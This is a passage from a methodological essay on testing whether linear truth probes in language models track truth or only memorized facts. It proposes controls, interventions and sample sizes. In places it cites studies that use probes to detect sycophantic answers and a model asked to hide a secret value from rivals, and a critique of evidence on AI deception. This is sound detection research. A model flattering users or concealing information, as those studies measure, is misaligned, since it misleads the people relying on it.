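For some larger models, researchers have already controlled how often certain texts appeared in training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on an ordinary English corpus, and the other on the same corpus with extra texts, each inserted a randomly chosen number of times, up to 256. Some of these texts are synthetic biographies that give details such as a person's nationality and birthday.

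A researcher could train a probe on familiar facts and apply it to statements from the biographies, grouped by how often they appeared in the training data. Random assignment removes the link between frequency and popularity that complicates studies of real people. Testing a probe on the model trained without the inserted texts would measure how accurate guessing can be. This baseline is needed because Wei and colleagues chose names to suit the nationalities, so a name alone can hint at the answer. Birthdays also allow a version of the age test, because the training data may repeat two people's birthdays many times without ever stating who was born first.

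Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized a text less well than models trained on 100 billion tokens when both corpora contained the same number of copies. Researchers can therefore use corpus size to vary how well a model memorizes a text while keeping the number of copies fixed, although a larger corpus also changes the model in other ways.

Memory Dial changes the training objective and leaves the data alone. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, combine two losses:

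$$L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{std}} + \alpha L_{\text{mem}}.$$

The first loss is the ordinary next-token loss. The second, sharpened loss divides the model's raw token scores by a temperature, usually 0.1, before turning them into probabilities. At 0.1, differences between scores become ten times larger. With only two possible tokens, if the right one scores 1 lower than the other, the ordinary loss is 1.31 and the sharpened loss is 10. If it scores 1 higher, the losses are 0.31 and 0.00005. The sharpened loss therefore changes the model strongly until the right token has the higher score, and very little after that.

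Zhang and Emami trained models at six values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For each of five benchmarks, they put 50 test questions and their answers in the training data and held out 950 others. Accuracy on the added questions rose with $\alpha$ in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed. For the smallest model on science questions, held-out accuracy went from 43.6% to 43.1%.

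Another of their checks is less convincing. In GPT-2 Small, the perplexity of unseen text exceeded that of seen text by 5.70 at $\alpha=0$ and by 0.58 at $\alpha=1$. They interpret the smaller gap as stronger memorization, but memorizing the seen text should lower its perplexity and widen the gap. Some memorization also occurs at $\alpha=0$, because ordinary training causes it. Higher values of $\alpha$ made the models' outputs more repetitive, so $\alpha$ affects more than the recall of particular facts.

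Zhang and Emami did not train truth probes, but a researcher could add probes to their method and use it in the synthetic world by training several models on identical text at different values of $\alpha$. Each model would need its own probe, because separately trained models can represent the same information along different directions. The unseen comparisons are again the informative statements. For them, the recall explanation predicts an AUROC near 0.5 at every value of $\alpha$, and the general explanation predicts that AUROC will follow the model's accuracy.

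### Controls for the probes

A frozen probe tests whether new statements separate along the direction found on familiar facts, while a retrained probe tests whether they separate along any direction. An experiment needs both, but retraining can create differences that aren't in the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared 14 wordings of the system prompt in the game with a secret value. On conversations with rivals, probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all the wordings. The retrained probes had been trained only on conversations with allies, which can't distinguish the truth from the requested answer. In the two-passage design, the retrained probe should be trained on every type of statement under both passages and tested on new items.

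Shuffled labels show how accurate a probe can be when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. Hewitt and Liang introduced a related method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, the same one every time it appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. But a probe that tracked plausibility would also be more accurate on the real task than on the control task, so selectivity can't show that a probe tracks truth.

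The shuffling should preserve any structure that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success on a task from hidden states at different positions. Because success rates varied by position, one control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still outperformed the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. For the dovrin item, the equivalent is to swap "true" and "false" at random within each pair of passages.

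The researcher must then repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the choice of layer. When Vicidomini did this with 45 pairs of sentences, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 across the shuffled runs and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of them. A score of 0.62 at the best layer on the real data could therefore easily have arisen by chance.

A text-only baseline tests whether simple features of the wording predict the label. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA using six features, such as answer length and the number of negation words. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies scored between 0.84 and 0.97 at detecting answers that flattered the user, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes on hidden states. On the dovrin item, a classifier that counts words in the passage and the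 statement must score 0.5, because the two passages contain the same words the same number of times. The baseline has to be simple because a more capable classifier could use the passage to determine whether the statement is true.

Researchers should report results for every layer. Poulis and colleagues found that arithmetic truth continued to emerge through the late layers, so the best layer for familiar facts may be too early for a calculation. If the main result concerns one layer, researchers should choose that layer using a separate set of items. The position where the probe reads the state also affects the result. When Vicidomini left out the full stop and read the state at the answer word, AUROC averaged 0.534 even before the first layer, because the probe could use the identity of the word.

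Finally, the researcher needs to check that the model can answer correctly. Vicidomini informally gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a few puzzles about made-up words, in which a grok is heavier than a blarn and a blarn is heavier than a fendu. The model didn't complete the deduction, so a probe's failure on such statements would have meant little. For the dovrin item, the researcher can ask about all four statements after each of the two passages and keep the item only if all eight answers are right. A model that always answers "yes" would get four right, and one that guesses at random would pass about 0.4% of the time. These questions belong in a separate run, because asking for a judgement can change the truth direction.

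### Intervening on the direction

Even a probe that passes these controls may detect information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked features of Gemma-2-9B's hidden states twice, by their contribution to a truth probe and by their effect on the model's true-or-false answers. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features most important to the probe were not among the 100 that most affected the answers.

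*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why deleting a probe's direction can be a misleading test of whether a model depends on the value the probe reads. Suppose a model stores the same value $y$ twice, as the hidden state $(y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The original probe fails, but a retrained one can read $y$ from the second number. If the model's later layers also read $y$ from the second number, the model's answers won't change, even though they still depend on $y$.

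In Jiang's experiments on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, probes retrained after this kind of deletion regained their original accuracy. Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could recover the information. In two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned, this reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. These tasks did not involve truth, but the same check is possible for any linear probe.

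For the two-passage design, shifting the hidden state is more informative than deleting a direction. After passage A, the model reads "The dovrin is nocturnal", and the researcher shifts the hidden state at the end of that statement towards "false" along the mass-mean direction computed from familiar facts. The researcher then asks the model whether the statement is correct and, in a separate run, whether it is incorrect, so a shift that only promotes the word "no" can't pass both tests. The controls are shifts of the same size along a random direction and along a direction fitted to text probability.

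If the shift changes judgements about dovrins and familiar facts by similar amounts, the model probably uses the direction for both. If it changes neither, the direction could still be useful for detection. *Position* (2026), a critique of evidence in research on AI deception, similarly argues that failed steering weakens a claim about mechanism but doesn't show that a feature is useless as a detector.

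### How many statements are enough

For $n_1$ independent true statements and $n_0$ independent false ones, the standard error of an AUROC whose real value is 0.5 is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}.$$

With 100 true and 100 false statements, the standard error of the AUROC for a probe with no information is about 0.04, so such a probe would usually score between 0.42 and 0.58. With 400 of each, the standard error is about 0.02 and the range narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54. A researcher needs about 130 true and 130 false statements to have an 80% chance of detecting a real AUROC of 0.60 at the 5% significance level, and about 520 of each to detect an AUROC of 0.55.

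The cases in the two-passage design aren't independent. A hundred items like the dovrin one give 400 true and 400 false cases, but the eight cases in each item share a bird and a pair of passages. If scores never varied among an item's four true cases or among its four false cases, the standard error would be about 0.04 instead of 0.02. However, pairing can reduce the error, because features common to both passages cancel.

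Resampling by item handles both possibilities. The researcher draws 100 items at random with replacement, keeps all eight cases from each, recalculates the AUROC and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. When a single statement appears under two passages, the researcher resamples the pair. To compare a frozen probe with a retrained one, the researcher should calculate the difference between them on the same resampled items each time.

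Test items should cover many kinds of inference, because even a thousand items about nocturnal animals give a precise estimate for only one kind. Researchers should also report results separately for each kind. In the synthetic world, they need to train several models from different random starting points, because testing one model on thousands of statements still measures the result of only one training run.

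### Results that would remain ambiguous

Suppose a model answers every dovrin question correctly, a retrained probe scores 0.95 and the frozen probe scores 0.55. The model may represent the truth of claims about a passage along a different direction from the truth of memorized facts. It may instead treat the birds as fictional and represent truth in a story separately from truth in the world. Or the two kinds of truth may share a direction that the frozen probe captures only partly because irrelevant variation in the new prompts obscures it.

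Training a probe on familiar facts and dovrin items together, then testing it on new calculations, could help separate the explanations. Success on the calculations would favour a shared direction, but failure would leave all three possibilities open.

If the retrained probe also fails, the model may assess whether a statement is true only when asked. However, a probe used after such a question could be detecting the planned reply instead of that assessment.

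A mixed result could be just as hard to interpret. If the frozen probe works on passages but not on calculations, the direction may represent matches with the passage but not the results of calculations. Or the model might complete the calculation too late to compare it with the stated answer, as *The Validation Gap* found for some arithmetic errors. If the probe works on affirmative statements and gives reversed results on negated ones, it could be tracking either a match or an expected word, and only the probabilities of the final words could distinguish the two.

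Results from the synthetic world may not extend to large models trained on ordinary text. If the small model's truth direction covers derived facts, that shows what a small model can learn from text in which truth helps to predict what follows, but a large model might not learn the same thing from ordinary text. A negative result would be equally hard to extend, because a large model is trained on far more kinds of statement and may be more likely to represent their truth in a common way.
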